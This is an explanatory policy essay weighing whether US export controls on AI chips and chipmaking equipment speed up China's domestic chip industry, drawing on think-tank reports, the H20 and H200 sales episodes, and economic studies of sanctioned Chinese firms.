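# Do US Export Controls on AI Chips Speed Up China's Own Chip Industry?

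## The controls and what "backfire" would mean

Since October 2022, the United States has broadly restricted sales to China of AI chips, which train and run AI models in data centres, and of the machines used to make the chips. Critics argue that the restrictions backfire because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia, the American market leader, will spend their money on Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and China will get its own chip industry sooner. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that this would weaken the American position in AI. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, adds that American firms need foreign revenue to pay for their next generation of products.

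Defenders of the controls answer that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before they were imposed. Its government set out in 2014 to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Defenders also argue that the controls have kept Chinese output far below the level it would otherwise have reached. The two camps often have different controls in mind and mean different things by "backfire". Distinguishing these controls and meanings requires some knowledge of how chips are made.

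### Making an AI chip

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* lists three steps in making an AI chip: design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia designs its chips and pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. Huawei, the Chinese electronics group behind the Ascend AI chips, has worked the same way. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC, which the Chinese state partly owns, is the most advanced in China.

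A foundry builds circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography prints each layer's pattern with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer features. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) describes two methods. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. They cost $150 million to $400 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and cheaper and work at 193 nanometres. A foundry can still make advanced chips with DUV if it exposes the same layer two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning. A modern 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need repeated exposures. Each extra exposure takes more machine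 time and adds another chance of a defect.

"7-nanometre" names a process node, or generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more advanced processes. Each node needs machines that etch, deposit and inspect material, and American firms supply many of them. A foundry's yield is the share of the chips it makes that work, so a foundry with a low yield can own plenty of machines and still ship few chips. Yield tends to rise with production volume because engineers learn from each batch, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains.

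The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. An Nvidia H100 has six memory stacks around a central processor. Epoch AI, a research institute, counts advanced processors, HBM and advanced packaging as three separate inputs, all of them necessary. A country with processors but no HBM therefore could not make finished AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging capacity, by value, in 2025.

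Finally, most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and customers who leave Nvidia have to re-solve many problems that CUDA already solves for free. Google needed two to three years to get much benefit from moving its work to its own chips and software, and CSIS expects a Chinese AI developer like DeepSeek to also need several years to move from CUDA to Huawei's equivalent.

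### Chip controls and equipment controls

Chip controls restrict Chinese buyers' ability to buy or otherwise access finished AI chips. Equipment controls restrict the sale of chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands and Japan have their own in addition to the American ones. The two kinds of control push Chinese chip production in opposite directions. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has a reason to order from Huawei, but Huawei's foundry may be unable to fill the order if it cannot buy the machines.

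Both kinds have precursors in 2019. On 16 May the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exporters may sell controlled goods only with a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also named 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States, about half of them in China, and set a presumption of denial, meaning officials would normally refuse a licence. The stated grounds were alleged violations of sanctions on Iran, not concerns about AI. In 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American technology, and Huawei lost its supply from TSMC.

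The other step was to stop ASML from selling an EUV system to a Chinese customer, a sale the Dutch government had licensed. American rules covered a foreign product only if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and an audit put the machine below that line, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. American officials could not block the sale directly, so they lobbied the Dutch government, up to the prime minister. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch government did not renew it. The American ambassador later acknowledged the pressure on the record, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). ASML has never named the customer, though press reports identified it as SMIC. The ban has held since. Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML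 denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, quote the company's June 2026 statement that it has never shipped an EUV machine there.

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole, not just to named companies, and covered both chips and the equipment used to make them. Exporters needed a licence to supply equipment to any factory in China that made logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The equipment restrictions took effect that day and the chip restrictions on 21 October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The chip restrictions covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed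 of their connection to other chips. Nvidia therefore lowered only the connection speed of its A100, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result to China as the A800. It also sold a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

Those sales were legal for about a year. On 17 October 2023 the government dropped the test of connection speed, kept the limit on processing power and added a limit on performance density to catch designs that might stay under the first. The new chip limits took effect on 16 November, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). A separate rule in the same package controlled more types of chipmaking machine. The Dutch and Japanese governments had informally agreed in January 2023 to restrict some lithography tools too, but the Dutch tightened their controls in stages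 until September 2024, and Chinese foundries bought heavily in the meantime.

On 2 December 2024 the government extended the controls to HBM and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 names to the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* classes the HBM restriction as a chip control, which is legally correct because memory is a finished product. Economically, it works more like an equipment control, because it denies Huawei a part it needs to complete an Ascend. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), named two objectives: to slow China's development of AI with military uses, and to impair its development of an "indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". Slowing indigenization, the replacement of foreign chips, tools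 and software with Chinese ones, was therefore an official aim. The government has since both tightened and loosened its policy. In 2025, for example, it restricted Nvidia's H20 and then allowed it.

### Weak and strong backfire

Weak backfire means that the controls make Chinese chip production grow faster than it would have without them. Strong backfire means that the controls leave China with more compute, or the United States with a smaller lead, than they would have had otherwise. Compute is total processing capacity, roughly the number of chips times the performance of each, and it includes chips from abroad. Weak backfire can therefore occur without strong backfire. For example, Chinese factories may double their output while Chinese AI developers end up with less compute, because they lost more in imports than they gained from domestic production.

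Two papers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, show how different these claims are. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* holds that the controls have "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive for self-reliance. CSIS's paper on DeepSeek argues that without the controls China might already be ahead of the United States in AI, which is compatible with the first paper's claim.

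Each definition needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the controls. Growth in Huawei's sales after 2022 counts as backfire only to the extent that it would not have happened otherwise. Demand for AI chips rose worldwide in those years, and Huawei was well placed before the 2022 rules. It had a 7-nanometre AI chip due for production at TSMC in 2020, and the Chinese leadership had ordered government agencies and many state-owned enterprises to get rid of foreign technology within three years. CSIS concludes that Huawei was about to become a serious rival to Nvidia in China when the American rules of 2020 cut it off from TSMC. If so, much of its later growth would have happened without the controls, and perhaps earlier.

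Some defenders of the controls deny even the weak version. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes a counterfactual in which SMIC receives its EUV machine in 2019, buys many more with state support, and becomes the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. The blocked sale is well documented, but the rest is conjecture, and it leaves open how many Chinese companies would have chosen Huawei's chips if they could also have bought Nvidia's best.

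A counterfactual also has to specify which controls to remove. AI Frontiers imagines a China with access to chipmaking equipment, while ITIF objects to the effective ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. A critic of the H20 ban can consistently support selling China the chips while still withholding the equipment, so proof that equipment controls slowed SMIC does not refute this position. Even if the chip bans sent orders to Huawei, that does not show how the controls as a whole affected Chinese output.

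Measuring the American lead requires an estimate for the United States as well. As CSIS points out, Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill since 2022, so the chips it could not sell to China went to other customers, most of them American. Controls can therefore widen the lead even while Chinese output rises. ITIF fears a slower effect in the opposite direction, in which lost sales, such as the $5.5 billion hit Nvidia reported from the H20 restrictions, leave less money for research.

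The answer also depends on what the controls are for. A government that wants a lead in AI for a few critical years can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry at the end of them; CSIS's DeepSeek paper claims only a "meaningful, though far from permanent" edge. If the purpose is to keep China dependent on American chips and software permanently, weak backfire is already a serious loss. If it is to protect American firms' sales, the controls do harm from the first day, whatever Huawei does. The year matters as well, because China loses imports at once, while any gain in domestic production takes time.

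### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without controls China makes 1 unit of compute a year, growing by 30 per cent annually, and imports 10 units, growing by 20 per cent. With chip controls alone it makes 2 units, growing by 80 per cent, and obtains a constant 1 unit from abroad. With equipment controls as well, domestic growth is 40 per cent and everything else stays the same. China's total supply in each year is then:

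| Year | No controls | Chip controls only | Chip and equipment controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 11.8 |
| 11 | 92.2 | 1,286 | 82.0 |
| 12 | 112.5 | 2,315 | 114.4 |

Weak backfire occurs from the start in both cases with controls, because domestic output is higher and grows faster. Strong backfire, measured by yearly supply, begins in year 5 under chip controls alone (about 38.8 units against 28.6). When equipment controls are added, it begins only in year 12 (about 114 against 112). Under both kinds of controls, critics who say the policy sped up Chinese production and defenders who say it left China with less compute would both be correct for more than a decade.

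These dates shift a little depending on the measure. Chips last for several years, so one could count all the chips China has acquired since year 0. By that measure, strong backfire begins in year 6 in the first case and year 15 in the second. Another measure is the American lead in yearly chip supply. If American buyers took every chip that China could not import, that lead would stay larger than it would be without controls until year 6 in the first case and year 16 in the second.

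The growth rate of domestic output matters far more than its starting level. Cutting the rate under controls from 80 to 40 per cent delays strong backfire by seven years, whereas starting with 1 unit of domestic output instead of 2 delays it by one year, to year 6. If domestic output grows at 30 per cent, the same rate as without controls, yearly supply does not overtake the uncontrolled case until year 29, and at 25 per cent it never does. High rates soon give absurd results if extended too far. By year 12, growth of 80 per cent would give China about twenty times the supply it would have had without controls.

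## How controls could push China to make its own chips, and the objections

In the invented example, the outcome depended mostly on how much faster Chinese output grows with the controls than without them. Critics' explanation of why it should grow faster rests on three premises. First, Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia order from domestic suppliers instead. Second, those orders improve the suppliers by bringing them revenue and manufacturing practice, and by leading programmers to write for Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Third, without the controls, these changes would not have happened, or not as fast. Even if all three premises are true, they establish only weak backfire.

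### Where the orders went

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this argument. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China (Fortune, 2025). That December, at an event recorded in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said the United States had "conceded" the market, so Chinese researchers would build their own complete set of AI technology, from chips to applications, and then export it. He cited Huawei's 5G equipment as a precedent, saying that American policy had confined the company to China, where it had a billion phone users to itself and grew to scale before selling abroad.

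Huang has a large commercial interest in the argument. He put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written evidence that day, Huang still wanted the world's AI infrastructure built on American technology, but he did not repeat the claim that controls help Huawei (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Supporters of the controls can have commercial interests too. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supports the controls, which deprive its Chinese competitors of compute.

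The fall from 95 per cent to zero did not happen in 2022. Nvidia designed a weakened chip, the H20, to comply with the controls, and sold hundreds of thousands of them to Chinese customers. The H20 brought in $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Sales collapsed only after the American government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and the Chinese government, once the restriction ended, told companies not to buy it. Huang joked at the CSIS event that Nvidia was the first company both sides had banned. The controls therefore explain only part of the loss.

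CSIS has the fullest evidence that domestic suppliers gained. A paper on localization from its Renewing American Innovation programme cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that these suppliers would take 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, and at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. Huawei's phones are an earlier example of the same shift to Chinese suppliers. Five years after Huawei lost access to American technology, its Pura 70 series had 33 components from Chinese suppliers and only five from elsewhere, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

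These figures support the first premise, but market share is a poor measure of production. If imports stopped and domestic output stayed the same, the domestic share would still rise to 100 per cent. The localization paper also concedes that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of the shift.

Some of the lost orders also never reached a Chinese chipmaker. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, though Brookings considers the scale marginal, and others buy smuggled ones. Singapore charged three men with obtaining servers containing banned Nvidia chips under false pretences, part of purchases worth $390 million. Judging by prices, many buyers still seem to prefer Nvidia. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, about three times the price a year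 earlier, according to a person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those prices are hard to reconcile with Huang's statement, in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, that Huawei is "flourishing in our absence" and China already has enough chips.

### Whether orders make the suppliers better

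Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by Brookings, argues that large purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips could slow China's adoption of domestic chips and give Chinese cloud companies and developers less reason to adapt their software to local hardware. He adds that the purchases would renew China's dependence on a platform that the US government has repeatedly shown it is willing to restrict.

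Software matters here because the work accumulates. The first developer to move a model to Ascend has to find the faults in Huawei's tools and write whatever is missing. The next developer has less to do, and each move weakens the advantage that CUDA gives Nvidia. Huang raised the same concern in an April 2026 interview, reposted as *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), where he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

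By June, according to Brookings, DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model to run on Ascend. Yet in July Chinese officials reportedly told DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models. Chinese software has evidently come further in inference than in training.

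ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* focuses more on money. It argues that shutting American companies out of China gives Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace them and a larger market. Its main example is Huawei. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019. Huawei then moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making the 910B, with the 910C due in 2025.

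This example is weaker than it looks. ITIF calls the 910B a "slight improvement" on a chip from three years earlier, which sounds more like a delay than an acceleration. Chinese foundries also missed out on some of the manufacturing practice, because Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million of the dies for its later Ascend chips. ITIF also cites analysts who expected the 910C to match Nvidia's H100, but DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60 per cent of the H100's performance, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

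Chris McGuire raises a more general objection, that China cannot make enough 910Cs to meet existing demand. A supplier learns by filling orders, so if Huawei already sells every chip its foundries can produce, customers turned away by Nvidia only lengthen the queue. Extra demand can still help by raising prices, bringing in advance payments and making investors more willing to finance new factories, but these take years to yield more chips, and equipment controls limit what the factories can install.

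Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would also rather not buy chips from Huawei, because they compete with it in cloud computing and AI. Some of them are designing their own. This still sends business to Chinese designers, but it splits revenue and software development among several incompatible products, so Huawei's Ascend line gains less than Nvidia loses.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

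Defenders of the controls mainly dispute the third premise. China's central government set up chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, before the 2022 rules, and added a third of 344 billion in 2024. The historian Chris Miller, quoted by ITIF, estimates that China's central, provincial and city governments have together spent the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the main US subsidy law for chipmaking, virtually every year since 2014.

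Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's paper on DeepSeek, notes that China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars even though no foreign government had tried to deny it the technology. If state support and domestic competition were enough in those industries, they could also explain the growth of Chinese chipmaking without export controls.

The comparison shows that China can build a leading industry without such controls. It is less clear whether, or how soon, it would have done so in chips, because the same policies had been working much more slowly there. China spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on chips and aimed to supply 70 per cent of its own demand by the end of 2025, but it reached about 30 per cent, according to CSIS. Before the controls tightened, Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market.

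CSIS attributes the slow progress largely to customers. For decades the government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but they resisted because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch, since they might suddenly lose their foreign suppliers. In this account, the state already had the money and ambition, and the controls added willing private buyers. This is the critics' best answer to Allen because it accepts that China's policy was old and still explains how the controls could speed up the country's chip industry.

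The equipment figures fit this account well. Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, above the official target of 30 per cent, and reached 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition. But CSIS thinks the gains probably came mostly from older process nodes, which are not the ones that limit AI chips. The government was also issuing its own orders, and in 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS counts such mandates as part of the response to the controls, while a defender of the controls would call them a continuation of the old policy. Market shares are not enough to determine which view is right. Estimates that compare sanctioned companies with similar ones are better evidence.

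This evidence is awkward for critics such as ITIF, which opposes broad bans on chips but supports the equipment controls, arguing that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". The clearest sign of accelerated substitution is in chipmaking equipment. If fear of being cut off made Chinese foundries try local machines, the equipment controls have themselves encouraged substitution, and ITIF has to argue that the delay they cause is worth it. ITIF accepts that China may innovate around some of these controls in time.

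Private buyers have not fully switched to Chinese chips either. In October 2026 Reuters reported that three of the largest, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had together ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that the controls allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. They would not have ordered so many if they no longer trusted American supply.

### The H20 and the H200

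Many critics conclude that the United States should sell China good chips, but not the leading ones, so that Chinese companies stay on Nvidia's platform. The US government tried this twice in 2025.

The first attempt involved the H20. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy it after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and in April the Commerce Department restricted it. In July the department reversed itself and promised licences, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. VectorShift gives sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than 2 per cent of the quarterly average for 2024. Brookings therefore slightly overstates the case when it writes that Nvidia never sold any after the reversal.

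The second attempt began in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Brookings describes the idea as getting Chinese companies "hooked" on less powerful Nvidia chips so they would not bother to develop their own. The Commerce Department approved about ten buyers, but by mid-May 2026 no Chinese company had bought an H200, and Trump said the Chinese "want to try and develop their own."

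A few Nvidia H200 chips reached China that summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August the Chinese government let ByteDance and Tencent import some under case-by-case licences. Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). People quoted by AsiaOne said that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

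Nvidia nevertheless reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In August Nvidia had forecast total revenue of about $108 billion for that quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. Brookings' statement in June that American companies had "exactly zero market share" was out of date within months, although the sales came to only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's forecast revenue.

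Then the American side stopped supplying the chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) linked the halt to increased scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to China.

### Why Beijing refused

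Beijing may want to be self-sufficient in chips whatever Washington does. Brookings offers a parallel from payments, an industry that export controls never touched. In the early 2000s China refused Visa and Mastercard licences for domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, was still clearly worse, and merchants put up with poorer service for years while UnionPay caught up. China lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2012, but gave Mastercard a licence only in 2020 and had still not given Visa one by June 2026. Brookings uses this history to explain China's refusal of the H200, but it also helps defenders of the controls, because it shows Beijing shutting out better foreign products without American provocation.

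The other reading is that Washington taught Beijing not to rely on American supply. Brookings itself considers this explanation fundamental, arguing that after the H20, Chinese officials expected the United States to cut off the H200 as soon as their companies depended on it. The timing supports this. Beijing let companies buy hundreds of thousands of H20s in 2024, two years into the controls, and blocked the purchases only after Washington withdrew the chip and then offered it again. But Chinese chips had also improved in the meantime, and a government that had always wanted independence would naturally wait until it had a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

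McGuire proposed a third explanation in December 2025. He wrote that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips, because Chinese companies were so short of compute that any American chip would help them. The price of H200 servers and the orders for weaker cards in 2026 showed that he was right about the shortage. His theory also implies that Beijing would let in a better chip once it was approved, but Beijing held most of the supply at the border for almost a year. It might have been holding out for Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, but the American trade representative said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi Jinping in May.

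Beijing's policy in 2026 looks more like rationing. It admitted enough H200s to help its leading companies train models and reserved much of the remaining demand for domestic suppliers. This is consistent with both a long-standing aim of independence and a reaction to losing access to the H20. Most plausibly, the aim predated the controls, and the H20 episode made Beijing more willing to accept the drawbacks of pursuing it.

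The difference matters only somewhat for the critics' remedy. If Beijing always intended to replace Nvidia, sales would have supplied China with compute until its own chips were ready, but would not have kept it dependent permanently. If the controls created the distrust, uninterrupted sales from 2022 might have kept Chinese developers on CUDA for longer, but the approvals of 2025 came too late to test that. In either case, American licences no longer determine how many Nvidia chips enter China, and the halt in November gave Chinese officials one more reason to keep it that way.

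## What studies of sanctioned Chinese firms found

Huawei shows why it is hard to tell what a sanction caused. The company's research spending rose by 23 per cent in the three years after the US added it to the Entity List, from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019 to 161.5 billion in 2022. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025) report in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that it had risen by 70 per cent between 2015 and 2018, so it might have risen more without the sanction.

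Economists usually address this problem with a difference-in-differences study. They measure how much sanctioned firms changed and subtract how much similar, unsanctioned firms changed. If sanctioned firms went from 10 patents a year to 16 while the others went from 10 to 13, the estimated effect is 6 minus 3, or 3 patents a year.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sanction. Researchers cannot observe this, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. The method also assumes that the sanction did not affect the comparison firms. If every Chinese company began buying local parts for fear of losing its American suppliers, both groups changed alike and the subtraction removes the effect. This is a weakness here because that fear is central to the critics' explanation of why Chinese companies finally accepted Chinese chips.

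### The 2007 rule

The best evidence for weak backfire (faster growth in Chinese production) comes from a rule that predates the AI chip controls by 15 years. In June 2007 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 remaining categories with firms that had imported only products in the dropped ones.

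Relative to the comparison group, the first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent, their patent applications by 41.3 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. They patented more in both the controlled technologies and unrelated ones, and the increase lasted until the data end in 2013. The increase came from private companies, but the sample had too few state-owned firms to give a clear result for them.

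The rule also affected Chinese companies that made the controlled goods themselves, which are the closest parallel to Huawei or a Chinese toolmaker. Their patent applications in the related technologies rose by 361 per cent, but this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm per year from a base of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to work out who supplied whom from tax invoices that begin in 2014. Some of those suppliers may have won their customers after 2007 because they had already developed a substitute, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

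The main comparison has a weakness too, because officials did not drop the 18 products at random. They considered each product's military usefulness, how much of it American firms exported and whether other countries sold it. Many of the controlled products were electrical machinery, while many of the dropped ones were optical and surgical instruments. If Chinese electronics firms were going to patent faster anyway, the study would wrongly attribute that increase to the rule. When Liu and colleagues matched firms by size, growth, industry and past research, patenting still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The patent result is therefore more reliable than the spending result. The additional applications do not seem to be worthless, since the number that the patent office later granted also rose.

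The firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison group.

### Firms on the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List give the critics less support. In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched Chinese firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent when adjusted for quality using citations. The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors; other firms patented no less than before, and possibly more. Firms with the largest stocks of patents also had smaller declines.

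Hayakawa and Yang studied research spending, which a company can change faster than its patent output, at manufacturers and information technology firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. Firms added to the Entity List from 2018 did not significantly change their research spending compared with matched firms. Several earlier studies had reported a rise in research intensity, which they measured as research spending divided by total assets. But Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6 per cent in the year firms were added to the Entity List, so the ratio could rise without any extra research spending. Using a second estimation method, they did not confirm the fall in assets, but they also found no increase in research spending.

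Government subsidies to the listed firms rose by about 23 per cent in the same year, mainly among firms whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial. The estimate therefore combines the effects of the sanction and Beijing's response. Without the subsidies, research spending might have fallen. The study follows firms for only about a year after listing, so it would miss slower effects.

In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), economists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, measured the financial health of listed firms. They estimate that listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its workforce by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent on average, and that the losses in revenue and jobs grew over five years. They found no significant effect on solvency, and concluded that the sanctions shrink firms without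 putting them out of business. The data cannot fully support the claim that firms stay in business. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list had enough financial records to study, and each of those firms needed at least three years of data after listing, so the sample would exclude a company that collapsed quickly.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) of Peking University, reports that companies on the Entity List increased both their research spending and their patenting. The patent finding conflicts with the World Bank's. The sample contains only 46 listed companies, all traded in mainland China, while Cao and colleagues identified 182. Hayakawa and Yang used the same stock exchanges and found no rise in research spending, so the result seems to depend heavily on the choice of years and comparison firms.

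### Suppliers, competitors and foreign toolmakers

Sanctions could speed up Chinese production even if they hurt every sanctioned company, provided that other Chinese companies gain more than the sanctioned ones lose. Investors expected some to gain. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that shares in Chinese suppliers of a newly sanctioned company beat the market by 3.48 per cent around the announcement, while shares in its American suppliers lagged the market by 2.93 per cent. The Chinese suppliers then innovated more, as did other Chinese firms that imported the same American goods as the sanctioned companies.

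State-owned firms led both increases, whereas private firms had driven the response to the 2007 rule. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a private company that looks for a substitute is probably protecting itself, while a state-owned one may be following a policy that Beijing would have pursued anyway.

Cao and colleagues found a narrower benefit. Patenting rose modestly in fields that supply inventions to the sanctioned fields, but fell in fields that draw on inventions from them. It also fell among unlisted firms in the same field as a sanctioned company. This conflicts with the Peking result for competitors, but Cao and colleagues define competitors by the technology they patent, while the Peking team defines them by the goods they import.

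*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, estimates that export controls on Chinese customers cost the average affected American supplier $857 million in market value, and $130 billion in total across all affected suppliers. The suppliers' revenue, profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They stopped selling to some Chinese companies that were not on any list, apparently because they feared these companies would pass the goods on, and over three years they did not find replacement customers in the United States or elsewhere. The listed Chinese companies, by contrast, formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers.

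These losses partly support ITIF's fear that the controls will weaken American research, and so does Liu, Ruan and Zheng's finding that the value of American suppliers' patents declined. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a defender of the controls, replying to a co-author of the New York Fed study, accepts that American firms lose sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. The average supplier's losses are also a poor guide to how the controls affected Nvidia, which had more orders than it could fill after 2022.

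Foreign toolmakers gained most clearly from the controls. In the European Commission working paper *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied four rounds of American product controls between 2020 and 2023. They compared exports of the targeted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of untargeted chip-related products to China. American chip exports to China fell by about 22 per cent. Other producers' exports of targeted chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 per cent, or roughly $11 billion above the earlier annual average. These equipment exports rose by 139 per cent from the European Union and 65 per cent from Japan, but Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell.

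Chinese foundries bought these machines because they were replacing American suppliers and expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to tighten their own rules. They may also have needed the machines for new factories they were building anyway. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for broader shifts in Chinese demand, the estimated increase fell from 66 to about 37 per cent.

China's stockpiling of imported chipmaking machines complicates the idea that the controls backfired. The machines let China make more chips, but buying them may have delayed the development of Chinese equipment, because a foundry that has just bought a Dutch machine has less need of a Chinese one. Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of world chip production rose sharply in 2023. They attribute this mainly to factories that the government had supported for years, and their figures do not separate advanced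 chips from older ones.

### Why the results differ

Restricting a product affects a company differently from putting it on the Entity List. After 2007, Chinese importers lost access to particular goods but could still buy other American products and work with American engineers, so they had specific goods to replace and kept most of the resources to do it. A company on the Entity List usually needs a licence for everything that falls under the American export rules, and it tends to lose its American research partners. Its Chinese competitors can still buy American parts, so customers have a reason to switch to them. When a rule covers the whole country, no Chinese competitor has that advantage.

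The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different things. The importers in the 2007 study, for example, filed more patents even as their sales fell slightly.

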